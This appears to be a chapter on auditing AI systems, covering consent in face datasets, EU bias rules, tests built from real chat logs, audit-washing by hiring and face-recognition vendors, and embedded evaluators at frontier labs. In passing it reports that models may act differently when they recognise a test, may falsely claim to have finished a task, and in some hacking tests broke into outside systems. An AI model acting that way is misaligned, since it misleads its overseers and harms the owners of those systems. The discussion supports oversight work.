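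NIST handled the data for its 2019 study of demographic differences more carefully. Craig Watson, a manager at the institute, said in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias* that the study used about 18 million images of 8 million people. The images came from arrests, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings, and went through legal and privacy reviews before NIST received them. Vendors submitted their software, and NIST ran it on its own computers without sharing the images.

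This kind of secure testing environment prevents further copying of people's photos and stops vendors from training on the test images. But it requires vendors to hand over working software, which most independent researchers have no power to demand, and outsiders cannot inspect the images to check the results. It also doesn't resolve the lack of consent, since someone who needs a visa can hardly refuse to be photographed.

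### What consent costs

Sony's AI research division instead paid people for their pictures. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, FHIBE, which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Each person signed a consent form that explained how their biometric data would be used, and can withdraw later without losing the payment. The team promises to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible to keep the dataset's size and variety.

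The team painted over bystanders, licence plates and other identifying details, and checked every image by hand. The people photographed supplied their own pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess them from a picture. The team also asked about disability, pregnancy, height and weight but published only totals for these, because attaching them to each picture would have revealed too much.

Participants submitted 28,703 images at a cost of nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Only about a third made it into the collection, so each published image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, raising the cost per published image to about $74. That figure excludes the salaries of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. A small group of academic auditors could not easily pay for such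 a project, but they can now use FHIBE.

Payment also attracted fraud, so a project meant to guarantee consent could include people who never gave it. The team removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people because it suspected that someone else had submitted them. It then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14, which suggests that about 3.5% of subjects were still suspect before the final release. Vendors had offered more money for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, and Xiang and colleagues think this may have encouraged people to submit someone else's photographs.

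FHIBE is also an easier test than many collections copied from the web. People in its pictures tend to stand near the middle and close to the camera, and models did better on it for many tasks. It scored 69.6 on a measure of visual variety, higher than two earlier consent-based collections (28.7 and 41.9) but lower than three collections made without consent (86.2 to 151.2).

The dataset's size limits what it can show about face matching. Its 1,981 people form about 1.96 million different pairs, so a system that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce only about two false positives, far too few to compare groups. NIST's 8 million people form about 32 trillion pairs, so its data remains hard to replace for measuring the rare errors that matter most in police searches.

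Detailed labels can nevertheless reduce the need for more data. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced the difference to the greater variety of those people's hairstyles. A developer could make its model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle without collecting more photographs of women. If Diversity in Faces had come with a diagnosis like this, IBM might have needed fewer faces for its repairs.

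An auditor could avoid using real people in the test itself by generating artificial faces. The auditor could create thousands of them and change one feature at a time, such as skin tone, which is difficult with photographs of real people. But the image generator learns from real photographs, often taken without consent, and may draw underrepresented groups badly. A product could then do well on the artificial faces and still fail on real ones, so the auditor would need some real photographs to check the result.

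### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

European data protection law generally forbids processing sensitive data, such as a person's racial origin or health, unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for correcting bias, but only for providers (the companies that develop AI systems) and only for systems it classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, amends the Act. The amendment extends the exception to deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) and to all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

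Article 4a of the EU AI Act allows companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only when this is "strictly necessary." A company must first consider whether artificial or less sensitive data would do. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other safeguards, including replacing names with codes, controlling access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data promptly. The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing whenever it was necessary. In January 2026, the National Law Review reports, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter existing test, and the legislators did so.

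The change removes the common excuse that companies can't check for bias because the law forbids them to know their users' race, but it doesn't require them to check. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) describes a separate duty under the Act to examine datasets for bias. This duty applies to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for many of them until December 2027. For now, a company that doesn't want to find a disparity can often avoid checking for one.

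The exception also helps outside auditors less than it helps companies. A university team that neither develops nor deploys the system would generally need another legal basis for using sensitive data, and the limits on sharing may stop a company from giving the team its own data. Deleting the data promptly protects the people in it but makes an exact re-audit harder. The Gender Shades re-audit was convincing largely because the auditors still had the same portraits 15 months later.

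### Tests built from real conversations

For language models, the most revealing personal data is often what users type. Frontier models can recognise many artificial tests and may behave differently in them, so developers also build tests from real conversations. OpenAI, for example, has removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and used them to test new models.

The developer takes a sample of stored conversations, either at random or from an area of concern such as medical advice. Software removes names, addresses and similar details. The developer cuts each conversation just before one of the old model's replies and has the new model write that reply instead. People or another AI model check the new replies for a particular fault, such as lying about having completed a task. Because the user's words are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is in a test, and the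 share of faulty replies should be closer to the rate in everyday use.

The match is not perfect, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the user cannot react to the new one. If the original conversation involved a web search or a change to a file, the developer also has to replay or imitate that step, which may reveal that the conversation is a test.

Finding rare faults requires many conversations. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 replies, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Suppose a tenth of those conversations each contain one name or address, and the software removes 99% of them. About 30 people would still be identifiable from the remaining names and addresses alone.

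Some users may be identifiable from the story they tell. If a nurse in a small town describes a dispute with a hospital over a patient's rare disease, both the nurse and the patient could be easy to recognise without names. The nurse may have agreed to let the developer reuse the conversation, but the patient had no choice. Limiting the test to users who have agreed to this therefore protects only some of the people involved. It may also make the test less representative, because people who discuss private matters are probably more likely to refuse.

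A developer can have a model rewrite the conversations to replace real people and places with invented ones, but heavy rewriting can make the conversations look artificial again. The developer can also keep the originals on its own computers and let only a few staff read them. This limits exposure of the personal data, but outside auditors then have to trust the developer's choice of conversations and its count of the faults.

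Publishing the conversations would let anyone check the result, but a user who later regretted a prompt couldn't remove it from every copy or from a model that had trained on it. Chatbot Arena already shares conversations with vendors and has published some of them.

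## Audits used as endorsements

Most people who rely on an audit never read it. A buyer may see one sentence of it in a sales brochure, and a legislator may know only that the product passed. Buyers then take a result for one task and setting as approval of the whole product, and people stop asking whether the product should exist. Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses an audit to give a product more credit than the test supports. A company can do this without making a false statement, by quoting its auditor accurately and leaving out what the auditor tested.

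### Audits as reassurance

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, moving beyond company accounts into medicine, teaching and environmental protection. Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traces this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of a lesson or an operation directly, so they mostly check whether the organisation has proper records and controls. Organisations learn to produce good records, and the public feels reassured without having learned much about the work. Power calls such audits "rituals of verification".

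Power's argument concerns what audits fail to check, whereas *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), describes an audit that succeeds. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, uses an algorithm to find old people with few friends, then collects them with drones and turns them into food. Researchers test the algorithm on 900 images and find that it is biased. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but no more than 3.4% of any transgender or non-binary group. After the company adds data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups range from 41.2% to 56.9%.

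The widest gap shrinks from 43.9 percentage points to 15.7, a large improvement by the researchers' chosen measure. But the rate for white men stays the same. The company narrows the gap by killing more people in every other group, which raises the simple average across the groups from 9% to about 50%. To make the system accountable and transparent, the researchers also have the drone give each person ten seconds to object and a list of the variables behind the decision.

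Keyes and colleagues themselves then object that the audit treated every problem as a fault in the data or the design, so it did not cover whether killing old people was wrong, and that it gave the company "the stamp of scientific approval". A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), applies the same satire to language models. In it, researchers align the selection model with the values of many different societies, some of which would prefer to mulch infants or immigrants.

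The satire shows that a product can pass a fairness audit and still be indefensible. It is less helpful for products with a legitimate purpose. Employers have to choose among applicants somehow, for instance, so a fair evaluation would compare a hiring program's errors with those of human recruiters. Power also softened the earlier criticism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), arguing that auditing does not necessarily damage the work it checks and may improve it.

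### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue sells software for video job interviews. In April and May 2020, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited HireVue's ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scores recorded answers and games on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the case ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked applicants advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and human reviewers considered the rest.

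ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that the audit was not comprehensive and left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, which is different from checking whether high scorers did well in the job. It also wrote that the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

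When HireVue (2021) announced the results, it called the audited case "a representative use case". The company defended the word in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), saying that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most of its candidates take. The choice may even have worked against HireVue, because ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. Outsiders could not tell whether the typical assessment was better or worse than the audited one.

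HireVue's announcement also quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The quotation was accurate, and ORCAA was partly to blame for how broad it sounded. ORCAA had relied on interviews, documents and discussions with HireVue's staff, and had accepted the company's word on which repairs it had completed, a practice close to what Power describes. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page report.

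In the same announcement, HireVue said it had stopped analysing applicants' faces in new assessments. It described this as a separate decision made in early 2020, and ORCAA's report confirms that the change began before the audit. But a reader of the announcement could easily have credited the audit with the change.

Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing material and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". The privacy group EPIC (2021) objected to the product itself. It had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission a year earlier that HireVue's claims to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" were unproven and its tools invasive and prone to bias. The audit could not settle that complaint, because ORCAA took the eight qualities as given and assessed whether the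 software scored them fairly.

The audit did lead to changes. HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little for the software to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue now has the software score these answers, which closed the gap in how often each group went to human review. It is unclear whether those candidates benefited, because ORCAA's report does not compare the software's scores for them with the judgements human reviewers used to make.

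The hiring company pymetrics, whose software screens applicants by how they play simple games, allowed a more technical audit. It funded researchers at Northeastern University to examine the software, and they published the results with pymetrics staff, including co-founder Frida Polli, as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The team inspected the code and found it largely free of social bias but, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* points out, did not address whether the software picked the best applicants. Employers therefore could not take the audit as proof that the software was a good hiring tool.

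In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who directs the audit certification group ForHumanity, called the HireVue and pymetrics reports "a consulting gig" rather than audits, because no common standards existed. That is too dismissive of the pymetrics work, since reading the code can reveal faults that an interview would miss. But without a standard, a buyer who hears that both products "passed an audit" can't tell that one auditor inspected code and the other mostly interviewed people and read documents.

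### Accuracy scores as credentials

Clearview AI sells police a program that searches billions of photographs copied from the web. In October 2019, a three-member panel that included a former chief judge of New York tested the program with pictures of 834 lawmakers from Congress and the California and Texas legislatures. The panel rated it 100% accurate. Clearview promoted the result, saying the test used the same method as the American Civil Liberties Union's 2018 test of Amazon's software.

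The ACLU rejected the comparison when BuzzFeed News reported the test in February 2020. The ACLU had searched for politicians among arrest photographs, where any match was probably wrong, so it measured how often Amazon's software wrongly matched people whose photographs were absent. Clearview's panel searched for politicians in a collection that almost certainly included many pictures of them, so it measured how often the program found people whose photographs were present. The ACLU also argued that Clearview's product would threaten privacy whether or not it was accurate. Greater accuracy could even worsen that threat by making the program a better tool for tracking people.

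Face recognition vendors also advertise their places in NIST's rankings, as Idemia has done. The rankings are based on large-scale, independent measurements and are much better evidence than Clearview's panel. But NIST does not approve products, and its reports routinely state that naming a company implies no endorsement. A customer may also be using a different version or threshold than NIST tested.

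A high rank also means less when competitors are similarly accurate. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the accuracy gaps in the one-to-many test were narrowing. If the ten leading algorithms miss between 10 and 15 of every 10,000 true matches, the first and tenth differ by only 5, and poor lighting could easily outweigh that difference. The ranking would still help a buyer reject an algorithm that missed 500.

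### New York City's compulsory audits

HireVue and pymetrics chose to be audited, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* made audits compulsory for employers that rely on automated tools in hiring or promotion. Since July 2023, these employers have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

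impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it.

The ratio does not measure whether a tool chooses well. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The ratio can also hide large differences in rejection rates. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but the tool rejects the second group five times as often.

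Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. But an employer may interview only a few of the highest scorers, and the ratio between the groups' rates can be much lower at that cutoff. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's.

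| Applicants the employer takes | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
| Top fifth | 228 | 172 | 0.75 |
| Top twentieth | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The published audit would show only the 0.85, which looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for an employer who interviewed the top twentieth would be well below four-fifths. The auditor also has a good deal of freedom over the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law lets an auditor exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the report discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the problems their audit firm met when it built software for the law.

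For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from only 13. Most of the employers sampled were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The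 team calls the result "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is hiding a bad result.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But employers had a strong reason to withhold bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

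The auditors' impression can't be compared directly with the published ratios, because one low ratio is enough for a tool to break the rule. The 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so even nine low ratios could involve several tools. More direct evidence that employers withheld results comes from one employer that removed its report before the study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Published reports also omitted a fifth of all ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups, because the city's rules allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

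New York State's Comptroller later found that the city had hardly checked the reports that did appear. The Comptroller's review, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the review provides little information about employers that had published nothing.

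The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and promised closer review of published audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

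The law may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and the researchers think the law's main benefit could be making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them. But the published audits can't show whether discrimination has fallen, because employers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish theirs.

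### Whether a good result can justify use

Raji and colleagues argue that an audit can halt a product's use but cannot alone justify it. They call a benchmark like theirs a "necessary but insufficient condition" and a very low bar that companies should merely avoid tripping over. They want a wider audit to begin with the product's purpose. They point out that guessing people's gender from photographs can do harm even when the guess is right, for example by promoting stereotypes, and that the method has no place for non-binary people. Equal accuracy across groups does not solve these problems.

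Part of this asymmetry arises because most tests are narrow. Suppose half the products on a market treat every group acceptably, and a narrow test passes 95% of those but also 60% of the rest. A pass should raise a buyer's estimate of the chance that a product is acceptable from 50% to only 61%, while a fail should lower it to 11%. If a broader test passed the same share of acceptable products but only 5% of the others, a pass would raise the estimate to 95%. Better tests can therefore provide strong evidence that a product treats every group acceptably, but they can't settle whether anyone should sell it.

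A failed audit can also mislead. The audit that found errors in how Amazon's software guessed gender, for example, did not test its face matching. A failed audit justifies stopping a particular use of a system when the failure is relevant to that use.

Buyers need a standard for when test results count in a product's favour. If favourable tests counted for nothing, a hospital or employer deciding which product to buy, if any, would have only the vendor's word. Courts and regulators need such a standard too, to decide whether a company's claim was misleading. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes audits modelled on financial ones, in which the auditor checks a company against criteria fixed beforehand. This would make products easier to compare, but the criteria can be too weak, as they were in New York.

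IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels, and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for either claim. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC's complaint, it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those pictures. Variants can make software less sensitive to lighting or angle, but they add no new people, so they are a poor substitute for a wider range of faces.

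IntelliVision settled, and the FTC approved the final order in January 2025 by five votes to none. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. It also prohibits any claim about accuracy or lack of bias unless the company has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing". Each violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

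A good test is therefore useful to IntelliVision, which needs one under the order before it can advertise its software as accurate or unbiased. This is compatible with the position of Raji and colleagues, because the order controls what the company may say about its product and does not settle whether a particular customer should use it. The order also gives vendors good reason to make narrower claims. No finite test could establish "zero" bias, since even the National Physical Laboratory's error-free results did not rule out real differences between groups. But a company could support a statement of the error rates it measured for named groups, on a described set of pictures and at a stated threshold.

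## Who may test a system, and on what terms

After they were audited, IBM removed facial recognition from its public interface and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Both steps also limited who could test the products next. IBM made its change in September 2019, a month before Raji and colleagues ran their five-task test, so the Gender Shades series has no figure for IBM later than August 2018.

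### Products that ended and products that left public view

Withdrawing a faulty product is a good outcome if people stop using it, but if customers keep using it, the errors continue and outsiders can no longer measure them.

IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Developers who had built on its public product were no longer exposed to its errors, so those errors no longer needed auditing. But Mark Wilding reported in *The Verge* in 2023 that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics platform that would include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise, which covered general-purpose products. Outsiders could have tested the old product with just an account, but would need the government's cooperation to test the new one.

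Amazon's handling of Rekognition suggests that a company can restrict a dangerous use of its product without shutting out auditors. In June 2020 Amazon said it would stop police from using Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. Other customers could still use the product through the public interface, which is how Jaiswal and colleagues retested it in 2021.

Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police until a federal law regulated it. In June 2022 it also announced that it would retire its estimates of gender, age and several other attributes, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. It kept the option of using them in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. The retirement probably ended most of the harm from wrong age estimates, but an auditor checking whether the 29-point gap of 2019 had closed would have had to test the estimates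 by hand through the app.

Kairos's paywall is the clearest case of an audited product becoming harder to test while still on sale. Businesses could keep paying for it, but a student or a small newsroom probably could not. The company may have had ordinary commercial reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show that it wanted to avoid auditors.

### Testing without permission

The Gender Shades auditors used each product as a paying developer would. An auditor who uses a product in ways the company does not advertise may breach the company's terms of service or, in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers.

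A safety test of a frontier model may involve asking for help with a weapon or trying to get the model to bypass its safeguards, and companies' terms generally forbid both. Misuse-detection software can't easily distinguish these testers from attackers, so the company may suspend their accounts. Testers looking for the most serious faults are the most likely to lose access, and the remaining testers' published results could make a model look safer than it is.

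Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing. A company could still favour friendly researchers when deciding whom to protect, so Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet the testers and giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

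A tester can harm somebody other than the company. In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during several hacking tests, and a blanket legal protection for testers could have left the owners of those systems with nobody to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted" safe harbors that avoid this gap in liability and cover only auditors who follow established good practice. A company's promise not to sue testers also does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

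Even a fully protected tester has only black-box access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists 15 of its evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It produced 12 in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights, so METR could run the models without permission.

Inside access can also change what an auditor looks for. Raji and colleagues point to tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors began to examine companies' internal practices as well as the documents they submitted. Those companies then paid more of the tax they owed. An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't check how the developer collected its data or which tests it ran before release.

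### Access by agreement

Such terms can change quickly, as they did between METR and Anthropic. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied partly on a checklist of the company's assumptions but could not publish the answers (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it read another report unredacted and publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons were convincing (METR, 2026). For another review that year, METR could read five passages withheld from the public (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

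On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

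| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Depth | Employee-like access to internal tools, with a desk and equipment | Embedded in the company, within the agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
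| Delay | METR's first report came out a week after its visit ended | OpenAI can request one |

METR's first detailed report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

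This work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so its terms may not exactly match the newer ones. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one EconoTimes describes.

### How the terms shape the public record

An assessor can report only on risks within the agreed scope. METR's November report covers the pace of research in detail but was not meant to cover, for example, how well Anthropic protects its users' data. A company could steer assessors away from a weakness it knew about. Nothing published so far shows Anthropic or OpenAI doing so, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it.

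A company can also refuse a tester access altogether. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. UK AISI later examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the refusal was not a permanent break with British testers.

Short visits are well documented, but their effect on the findings is not. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year's work for one person. If serious incidents happened at random at a company, once every 26 weeks on average, an assessor who could see only events during an eleven-week visit would have a 65% chance of seeing none. Access to old logs reduces this problem if the company recorded the incident and the assessor has time to find it.

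Redaction has had the best-documented effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

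Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge it for themselves. This is a serious limit because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst with the same data might have settled on 1.4 instead of 2. METR itself got 1.4 from one public benchmark index when it included models from all developers. It offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

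The public version of an earlier Anthropic report could mislead readers even though it didn't contradict the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of this August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

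No published case yet shows OpenAI using its right to request a delay. But a three-month delay could push the publication of a critical finding past the release of the model it describes, or past a vote on a law. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions end.

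### The wish to be invited back

An assessor who depends on a company's permission has a reason not to upset it, and METR has described how this affects its work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored those models. None of the four had a right to approve the published report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

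METR writes that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this influenced the project. It let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. It set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful author might drop such a claim, but an assessor that didn't need the companies' goodwill might have worked harder to find out whether it was true. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

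Companies' right to withdraw without disclosure could distort the record more than any single omission. Suppose eight companies join such a project and two have serious problems. If both withdraw and nobody may say so, the published report covers six companies and contains no serious findings. METR has not said whether any company withdrew from its pilot, so this remains a risk.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

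The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor the way an AI company can remove an assessor. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access and computing credits from companies. Refusing payment removes one common source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

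METR's publications are some evidence that this dependence has not silenced it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its November report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic also has something to lose by expelling an assessor, since it has publicly presented METR's access as proof of its accountability. Neither point shows what METR would do if it found a danger large enough to stop a profitable product.

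### The case for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects the public. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it made redactions to METR's report to avoid speeding up other AI developers. This is partly commercial self-interest, but someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast could also want the redacted details kept from rival laboratories.

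Every outsider with deep access is also another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up large charges. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. If a company had to give deep access to every university team that asked, most of the teams receiving it would be unable to offer similar protection.

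These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they don't justify withholding the evidence from every public body. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, accepting the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the whole report to the company's board and sometimes its regulators.

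Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why even a confidential reading by experts may not be enough. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with settled rules, so a reader can learn a lot from a one-page opinion, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "auditing" such risks, and that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose grounds they can't examine. The argument is strongest for evidence with several plausible interpretations, which is much of what Anthropic redacted. It is weaker for the details of a dangerous capability, because publishing them could do more harm than an open debate would do good.

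### Levels of assurance and the White House accord

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much the assessor was able to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before its release.

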